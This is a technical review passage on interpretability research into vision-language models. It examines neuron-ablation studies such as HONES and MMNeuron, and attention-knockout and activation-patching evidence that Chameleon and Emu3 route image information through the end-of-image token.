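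In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that switching off neurons tied to one type of picture had a fairly small effect on scores. They compared five domains: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes and aerial pictures. In LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, they picked the 1% of neurons whose firing was most uneven across the domains, then switched off each domain's neurons. The largest drop was 4.0 points, on aerial pictures in LLaVA-NeXT. Some scores rose, including LLaVA-NeXT's on driving scenes, from 20.6 to 24.2.

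The same ablations changed LLaVA-NeXT's final hidden states by up to 50% of their length. Huo and colleagues concluded that the models don't make full use of domain-specific information. But ablating the same number of random neurons changed the hidden states by up to 33%, so a large part of the change may have been unrelated to the domain.

### How HONES ranks neurons

Wang and colleagues call their selector HONES. It first finds the attention heads that matter for a task, then looks for feed-forward neurons whose contribution to the right answer depends on those heads:

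1. Disturb each attention head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. Keep the heads whose disturbance harms the task most (30 in LLaVA, 25 in Qwen).
2. For each neuron, take the vector it adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Measure how much this vector directly raises the score of the right answer, and call the result *c*.
3. Disturb each chosen head *h* again and measure the neuron's new contribution, *c_h*.
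4. Average the falls in *c* over the examples, and combine them using weights *w_h* that reflect each head's importance:

score = Σ_h w_h × average of max(0, c − c_h)

Suppose a neuron adds 0.8 to the right answer's score. It adds only 0.3 when head A is disturbed, and 0.9 when head B is disturbed. If the heads' weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the neuron scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A neuron that adds 0.8 whichever head is disturbed scores zero, so the ranking should leave out constants like the one in the capital-city experiment.

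Disturbing a head affects only the neurons that come after it, so a neuron that comes before all the chosen heads scores zero, no matter how much the model depends on it. The score also ignores anything a neuron contributes indirectly, through later layers.

### Four tasks on the same pictures

The researchers used 12,000 photographs with annotated text in them, choosing neurons on 7,000 and testing on a separate 3,000. They kept the pictures the same and changed only the instruction:

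- Question answering, scored by accuracy.
- Reading the text inside a blue box, scored by similarity to the correct text.
- Writing a one-sentence caption, scored by overlap with captions that people wrote.
- Retrieval, in which the model judges whether each of 50 captions fits the picture. The score depends on how high the right caption ranks.

For each task, they removed the top 1% of neurons across all layers of the language model, about 3,500 in LLaVA and 5,300 in Qwen. The drops below are percentages of the intact model's score, not percentage points. The drops from removing a random 1% of neurons are in brackets.

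| Task | LLaVA-1.5: score | LLaVA-1.5: drop | Qwen2.5-VL: score | Qwen2.5-VL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.652 → 0.474 | 27.3% (0.9%) | 0.675 → 0.429 | 36.5% (2.5%) |
| Reading | 0.576 → 0.467 | 19.0% (1.6%) | 0.658 → 0.520 | 21.0% (2.0%) |
| Captions | 0.129 → 0.103 | 19.8% (2.3%) | 0.224 → 0.168 | 24.8% (3.3%) |
| Retrieval | 0.933 → 0.864 | 7.4% (0.1%) | 0.946 → 0.896 | 5.4% (0.2%) |

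Without the attention heads, the ranking produced an average drop of only 5.3% in LLaVA and 8.2% in Qwen, compared with 18.4% and 21.9% for the full method.

Wang and colleagues cite *MMNeuron* as the source of one of the rival selectors in their study. The original selector favours neurons that fire unevenly across domains, but their version favours neurons that fire on about half of the examples, so it is not a fair test of *MMNeuron*.

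### Removing one group at a time

The four top-1% sets overlap, so the researchers divided the neurons in them into 15 groups by which sets they belonged to. "Questions only" means neurons in the top 1% for questions and for no other task. Each cell gives the percentage drop in score for LLaVA, then for Qwen. A negative number means removing the group improved the score.

| Group removed | Questions | Reading | Captions | Retrieval |
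|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9 / 14.8 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
| Reading only | −0.5 / −3.4 | 6.5 / 9.2 | −0.4 / −0.9 | −0.6 / −0.3 |
| Captions only | 0.5 / 2.4 | −2.0 / −3.8 | 6.2 / 7.4 | −0.2 / 0.1 |
| Retrieval only | 0.3 / 2.0 | −2.3 / −2.7 | −2.7 / −2.9 | 2.7 / 1.8 |
| Questions + reading | 1.3 / 3.9 | 9.8 / 12.5 | – | – |
| Questions + captions | 0.5 / 2.1 | – | 5.0 / 6.1 | – |
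| Questions + retrieval | 10.7 / 26.0 | – | – | 6.3 / 3.4 |
| Reading + captions | – | −1.2 / −2.3 | 0.9 / −1.3 | – |
| Reading + retrieval | – | 2.0 / 2.7 | – | 0.4 / 0.8 |
| Captions + retrieval | – | – | −2.8 / 1.6 | −0.5 / −0.2 |
| Questions + reading + captions | 1.4 / 4.8 | 3.1 / 3.8 | 14.3 / 16.1 | – |
| Questions + reading + retrieval | 1.0 / 5.2 | 4.5 / 5.8 | – | 0.6 / 0.9 |
| Questions + captions + retrieval | 0.4 / 3.4 | – | 0.9 / 3.0 | −1.0 / 0.4 |
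| Reading + captions + retrieval | – | −1.2 / −2.6 | −0.6 / −2.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| All four tasks | 1.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
| Random control | 0.2 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.7 | −1.1 / 2.3 | 0.1 / 0.4 |

The first row shows how specific the questions-only neurons are. Removing them from Qwen lowers its question score by 14.8% and its other scores by 0.6% to 2.1%, so the model still reads text, writes captions and matches captions to pictures. On Barez and colleagues' measure of specificity, these neurons score 0.76 (14.8 / 19.4) in Qwen and 0.58 in LLaVA.

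Each column shows whether removing other groups of neurons harms the same task. Removing the neurons specific to the other three tasks changes Qwen's question score by −3.4%, 2.4% and 2.0%, so answering questions depends much more on its own group than on the other groups.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to 46 tasks in six language models by removing the top 0.1% of neurons. When neurons needed for language tasks were removed, the models made grammatical errors but their reasoning was largely preserved. When neurons needed for physical reasoning were removed, the models reached wrong conclusions but still wrote well-formed sentences.

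In HONES, the largest drops come from removing groups of neurons that several tasks share, and the researchers tested each of those groups only on the tasks that share it. Removing the group shared by questions and retrieval cut Qwen's question score by 26.0%, but they didn't measure the effect on reading or captions, so Qwen could need those neurons for almost any answer.

In both models, the group of shared neurons whose ablation most harms each task is always one tied to question answering. Wang and colleagues interpret question answering as a hub that supports the other tasks. The wording of the tasks may explain part of this pattern. Retrieval prompts require a yes or no answer, as do many questions about pictures, and HONES favours neurons that promote the words in the correct answer. Neurons that promote "yes" could therefore rank highly for both tasks.

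Which neuron groups matter also depends on the pictures. When the researchers covered the text in the photographs, removing the questions-reading-captions group lowered LLaVA's caption score by 4.4% instead of 14.3%, while removing the questions-and-captions group lowered it by 11.0% instead of 5.0%. Qwen's results changed in the same way.

### What the random control rules out

Removing a large group of neurons might lower a model's score whichever neurons it contained, so for each task the researchers also removed ten random sets, each the same size as the most damaging shared group. On questions, removing the random sets lowered Qwen's score by an average of 1.3%, compared with 26.0% for the shared group. In LLaVA, the drops were 0.2% and 10.7%. The number of neurons removed can't alone explain these differences.

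The control doesn't match the task-specific groups in size, but the earlier test, which ablated a random 1% of neurons, can serve as a comparison. Each of the eight groups contains less than 1% of the neurons, yet ablating it harms its own task more than ablating the random 1% does.

However, none of the random sets match the chosen neurons by layer or activity. HONES mostly picks neurons from layers 10 to 20 and from layer 26 onwards, and ablating random neurons from those layers might do more damage than ablating random neurons from the whole model.

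Removing a chosen group improved eleven of the Qwen results, and ten of the same cells also improved in LLaVA. The oddest case is the reading-and-captions group, which HONES ranks in the top 1% for reading even though both models score higher on reading without it. These neurons may directly make the right text more likely but do more harm through their effect on later layers. Small gains may also be noise, since removing random neurons improved LLaVA's captions by 1.1%.

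Some of the study's other figures look wrong. In a test on new datasets, the drops from removing the most damaging shared groups are 36.5%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 5.35%. Qwen has the same four drops when the whole top 1% is removed on the original pictures. Until someone checks the figures, they are poor evidence that the pattern holds on other data.

### Whether Qwen spreads its computation more widely

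Wang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons carries a disproportionate share of the computation. Their results support this about as well for Qwen as for LLaVA. Removing the top 1% of neurons hurt Qwen more than LLaVA on every task except retrieval. After subtracting the drop caused by removing a random 1%, the average drop was 19.9% in Qwen and 17.2% in LLaVA. Dividing by the random-removal drop instead gives a ratio of 15 for LLaVA and 11 for Qwen, which makes the computation look more concentrated in LLaVA.

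Like HONES, the four other selectors that estimate a neuron's effect on the answer all produced a larger drop in Qwen than in LLaVA when tested on question answering. Selectors based only on activations gave mixed results.

But 1% of Qwen's neurons is about 1,800 more than 1% of LLaVA's. The researchers tested only 1%, so the results don't show how the models would compare after losing equal numbers of neurons, or how few neurons would account for most of the damage. The evidence supports dependence on a few thousand neurons in both models, but not on as few as five.

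These results weaken the claim that Qwen models spread their computation widely, but they don't contradict Mann and colleagues' finding that Qwen2-VL kept its accuracy without 2,000 random hidden dimensions at layer 25. HONES removes selected neurons from every layer of a later model, in which removing random neurons also did little harm. A network can tolerate random damage because it depends on a small fraction of its units, which random sets mostly miss.

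Qwen2-VL is also vulnerable to a targeted ablation. In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) used activations and attention to rank its neurons by how they responded to image tokens, text tokens and special markers. Switching off 2% of them cut the model's score from 0.56 to 0.24.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) compared the two families again in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, this time on cultural knowledge. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a newer LLaVA, built on Mistral-7B, about pictures from 25 cultural groups. For each culture, they removed 1% of the neurons, choosing those that fired more often for that culture than for any other. Qwen lost 5.5 percentage points on questions about the chosen culture and 0.6 on the others, while LLaVA lost 1.4 and 0.6.

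With a different selector, LLaVA lost 4.4 points on the chosen culture, but it lost 4.4 points on the other cultures too.

Qwen's dependence on culture-specific neurons therefore looks more concentrated than LLaVA's, but this may be because the first selector suits Qwen better. That selector relies on differences in how often a neuron fires for each culture. The standard deviation of these firing rates across cultures was larger than their mean in 12% of Qwen's neurons, compared with 0.03% of LLaVA's.

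## One token in Chameleon and Emu3, many in LLaVA

A vision-language model can depend on a few token positions as well as on a few neurons or hidden dimensions. In *The Narrow Gate* (NeurIPS 2025, main conference track), Serra, Ortu and colleagues looked for such positions in six models. They found that Chameleon and Emu3, both trained from scratch on images and text, pass most of what they extract from a picture through a single token, while models adapted from a language model, including a version of LLaVA, use many. This seems to contradict the claim that dependence is more concentrated in late-fusion models.

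### The six models

Chameleon and Emu3 convert a picture into discrete codes with a tokenizer called a VQ-GAN, which learns to compress and rebuild images. Each code describes local detail in a small area, such as texture and edges. A single transformer then handles codes and words in the same way and can also output codes, which the VQ-GAN turns back into a picture. Both models count as early fusion, except that the tokenizer is trained separately.

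| Model | Language model it started from | How it takes in images | Generates images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, 7B and 34B | None | VQ-GAN codes | Yes |
| Emu3, 8B | None | VQ-GAN codes | Yes |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | Qwen2-7B | SigLIP encoder | No |
| Pixtral, 12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Its own image transformer | No |
| Janus, 1.3B | DeepSeek-LLM 1.3B | SigLIP encoder | Yes |
| VILA-U, 7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Codes from a tokenizer combined with SigLIP | Yes |

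The LLaVA in this section is a different model from LLaVA-1.5, which the earlier ablations used. Both are late-fusion models, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

Serra and colleagues also used a modified version of Emu3. Emu3's developers had released one version for generating images and another for discussing them, so the team fine-tuned the image-generating version on questions, captions and instructions to get one model that could do both.

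They call Chameleon and Emu3 "native", meaning that the models learned from scratch to produce both text and images. The term usually has a broader meaning.

### Blocking one token from reading another

All six models mark the end of a picture with an end-of-image token. It comes after the picture's tokens, so it can attend to all of them, and the text that follows can attend to it.

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to others. An attention head's output at token *i* is a weighted average of vectors *v* from the tokens it can see:

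output_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

To block token *i* from reading token *j*, the experimenter sets A_ij to zero. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to subtract infinity from the attention score before the head converts its scores to weights. The remaining weights then grow so that they still add up to one. If a text token gave 60% of its attention to the end-of-image token, 30% to other text and 10% to the picture, blocking the end-of-image token would raise the other two shares to 75% and 25%.

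This procedure removes only the route from the blocked token to the text. The token still passes through every layer, and the procedure sets no neuron or hidden dimension to zero. A knockout can therefore show that a route matters, but not how many units at either end the model depends on.

Serra and colleagues ran two main knockouts, each on 2,000 examples per dataset. The first blocked attention from the text tokens to the end-of-image token. The second blocked attention from the text tokens to the image's own tokens but not to the end-of-image token, so any information already stored there could still reach the text.

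VQAv2 consists of questions about photographs, scored by accuracy. MS-COCO asks for a caption, scored by its overlap with captions that people wrote.

| Model | VQAv2: intact | End-of-image blocked | Picture blocked | MS-COCO: intact | End-of-image blocked | Picture blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
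| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Chameleon-7B loses over 90% of its caption score without the end-of-image token and less than half without the picture's tokens. The four adapted models lose almost nothing without the end-of-image token and almost everything without the picture's tokens.

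A token can draw strong attention without being important. In Chameleon-7B, the 32nd token drew strong attention from the text, but blocking it changed nothing. Blocking only the last token of the picture lowered the caption score from 0.48 to 0.32, which is most of the loss from blocking the whole picture. Serra and colleagues write that no special token besides the end-of-image token plays a significant role, which is true of Chameleon-34B but too strong for the 7B model.

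### Emu3 and the question scores

Emu3 is an exception on VQAv2. Blocking the end-of-image token lowers its accuracy to 0.48, but blocking the picture's tokens lowers it further, to 0.42. With 2,000 questions, that gap is too large to be sampling noise. Yet according to the paper's summary, the single token matters more than the whole picture in both native models. The summary also gives Emu3's losses as roughly 50% across tasks, but the loss on VQAv2 is 16%. Emu3 has a narrow gate for captions, but for questions it seems to rely at least as much on the picture's own tokens. One possible reason is that a caption needs only the gist of a scene, while a question may ask about a detail that the end-of-image token leaves out.

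VQAv2 is also harder to interpret than captioning, because a model can answer many of its questions without the image. With the picture blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U can no longer write captions, so almost nothing about the image is reaching their text, yet they still score 0.37 and 0.39 on VQAv2. Chameleon's 0.40 is therefore poor evidence that it still gets information from the image, and its caption score of 0.27 is much better evidence. Running each model on the questions alone would measure its score without the image, as *From Vision to Language* (2026) does for models that answer questions about videos.

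The zeros for LLaVA and Janus are lower than blind guessing would give. Like the damaged Llama-3.3-70B, these two probably stopped giving answers in the required form, so part of the collapse may be general disruption rather than lost visual information. The same could explain Chameleon's 0.25, which is well below the blind models' scores.

### Replacing the token with one from another picture

A knockout can impair the model for reasons unrelated to the image. For example, text tokens might use the end-of-image token as an attention sink, in which case blocking it would disrupt their attention regardless of what it contained. Activation patching is a more direct test of the token's content, because researchers can predict a specific wrong answer and check whether the model gives it.

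Serra and colleagues chose 20 kinds of animal, arranged in ten pairs such as flamingo and great grey owl, with 100 pictures of each. For each pair they:

1. Ran the model on a picture of one animal (the target) and saved the end-of-image token's vector at some layer.
2. Ran it on a picture of the other animal (the base), followed by "This animal is a".
3. Replaced the end-of-image vector at that layer with the saved one and let the rest of the model run.
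4. Checked whether the target's name had become more probable than the base's.

At the best layers, the replacement had an effect in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, even though the image tokens still encoded the base animal and the text tokens could still attend to them. In LLaVA, the replacement had no measurable effect.

They also compared the full list of next-word probabilities after patching, *q*, with the list for the target picture, *p*:

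similarity = Σ min(q, p)

This is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have no word in common. It peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3, so patching reproduced most of the response to the other picture. The effect did not appear until about 30% of the way through the layers. Before that, the token is presumably still collecting information, and later layers would refill it with information from the base picture.

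Knockout and patching can disagree, so it helps to use both. Salazar and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-4B names an object, its last token normally takes the information directly from the picture. When they patched in question tokens from a run on a different photograph, 97% of the answers still followed the original picture. But when they blocked the direct route, accuracy didn't fall, because the model switched to information the question tokens had picked up. They conclude that knockout tests whether a model needs a route, while patching tests whether the model normally uses it. In Chameleon, the end-of-image token passes both tests.

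### How many tokens LLaVA needs

The evidence that LLaVA spreads information over many tokens is less direct. Serra and colleagues blocked either its end-of-image token or the entire picture, but never just some of the picture's tokens. Their results would be the same if LLaVA passed everything through only ten of those tokens.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are partly redundant, though less so than in InternVL2, which uses far more of them. Information is also spread unevenly across the image tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), replacing the tokens at an object's position with an average token made it much harder for the model to identify the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same result in three models, where removing the same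 number of random tokens did far less damage. So "distributed" here means that information about each part of the picture reaches the text from tokens at roughly that position, rather than through a single token.

Some newer models without an image encoder also need few of their image tokens in later layers. *PACE* (2026) discards image tokens in stages after the fourth layer. With 25% of the tokens kept, one such model's score on a general benchmark rose from 69.7 to 70.7, while the score of Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, fell from 78.4 to 69.1. A narrow gate would produce this difference, but so would many near-identical image patches, and the experiments did not test the end-of-image token. The model that improved also began from a pretrained language model, although the paper calls it native.

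### The same architecture after different training

If Chameleon's dependence on one token followed from its architecture, further training would not remove it. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples, half of them instructions about pictures and half VQAv2 questions. In one set of runs, they blocked the text from attending to the end-of-image token during training, and for comparison they ran another set on the same examples without the block.

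They tested the models with and without the knockout throughout training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the knockout still caused a large drop in performance. During masked fine-tuning, performance under the knockout rose close to that of the intact model on both captions and questions, while performance without the knockout stayed roughly constant.

This training took one pass through the data, about 117 updates with batches of 128, and changed only small matrices added to the existing weights (a method called LoRA). The number of layers, the tokenizer and the early-fusion design stayed the same. Brief training was therefore enough to change the ablation result substantially, and the unmasked runs show that the masking caused the change, not the extra data.

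The result resembles the one for image classifiers trained with dropout, which tolerated the loss of about as many units as training had silenced. In both cases the network learned during training to cope with the same damage later used in the test. The fine-tuned models have learned another route, but they may still use the end-of-image token when it is available. Patching the token again would show which route they rely on more.

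### Three proposed causes

Serra and colleagues suggest that three things together produce the narrow gate:

- **Generating images.** A model that must output both words and image codes has a reason to keep the two apart internally.
- **Training from scratch.** A model that starts as a language model already has an internal space organised around text, and its image vectors can move into that space.
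- **Low-level image tokens.** VQ-GAN codes describe local detail, while SigLIP's vectors already reflect what a picture shows, so there is more to translate before text can use the codes.

All three would widen the gap between image and text vectors, which Serra and colleagues measured. In Chameleon, image and text vectors stay almost at right angles, with a median cosine similarity below 0.1 at every layer. In LLaVA, the similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the last layers. When they clustered the vectors, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image vectors or only text vectors, while the clusters in LLaVA's later layers were mixed. This gap is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that the gap causes the gate.

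The study did not test any of the three causes separately by training models that differed in only one. Comparing existing models provides evidence about only one cause, image generation. Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no narrow gate, so image generation is not sufficient to produce one. It could still be necessary, because no model in the study learned from scratch to read images without also learning to generate them.

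The effects of training from scratch and of using VQ-GAN codes can't be separated here, since Chameleon and Emu3 combine both and the other four models use neither. Testing a language model later adapted to VQ-GAN codes would help separate them, as would testing a model trained from scratch on continuous image vectors. Serra and colleagues say they did not examine models of the second kind. These include the early-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues, which feed nearly raw patches into one transformer, so it is unknown whether early fusion without an image tokenizer leads to a narrow gate.

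### Concentrated in tokens or in dimensions

At any layer, a model's state is a grid of numbers with a row for each token and a column for each hidden dimension. Blocking or patching the end-of-image token tests one row of this grid, while zeroing a hidden dimension at every token tests one column.

Suppose each model has a four-by-four grid and answers correctly if the entries in its grid add up to at least 2. Model A's grid has 1s in the second column and 0s elsewhere. Model B's grid has 1s in the last row and 0s elsewhere.

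| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact total | 4 | 4 |
| Without the last token | 3, right | 0, wrong |
| Without the second dimension | 0, wrong | 3, right |

Model A is spread over tokens but concentrated in one dimension, and model B is the reverse. LLaVA could resemble A, and Chameleon B. Serra and colleagues' result would then be compatible with Mann and colleagues' claim that LLaVA-1.5 depends on a few hidden dimensions, however weak the evidence for that claim is.

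LLaVA-1.5 shows column-like concentration. According to *See What You Are Told*, some of its image tokens have massive activations in the same two dimensions as the opening text token. Those two columns stand out in several rows, but the information about the picture is elsewhere.

Chameleon may be concentrated in both ways, though the evidence comes from different tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed one direction from the residual stream of ten multimodal models while they worked on text-only problems. The direction *v* runs from the average image vector to the average text vector, scaled to length 1, and the ablation subtracts each token's component along it:

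h ← h − (h · v) v

At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on problems about following written directions but raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. Over a block of early layers, none of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Emu3 also lost more accuracy on spatial problems than on logic when the researchers removed half of the component at two layers.

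Unlike a single unit, a direction is a weighted mixture of all 4,096 hidden dimensions. Removing it can change every column slightly, so a test that zeroed dimensions one at a time could miss it. This kind of dependence also doesn't separate the native models from the adapted ones, because removing such a direction did selective damage in Qwen3-VL too, which has an image encoder. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing the size of the effect between models.

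None of these studies zeroed individual hidden dimensions in Chameleon while it described a picture. An experimenter could do this at the end-of-image token alone, zeroing larger and larger sets of dimensions and comparing each with a matched random set. If zeroing a few dimensions ruined the captions and zeroing the random sets did not, that would suggest that image information reaches the text through only a few dimensions of a single token.
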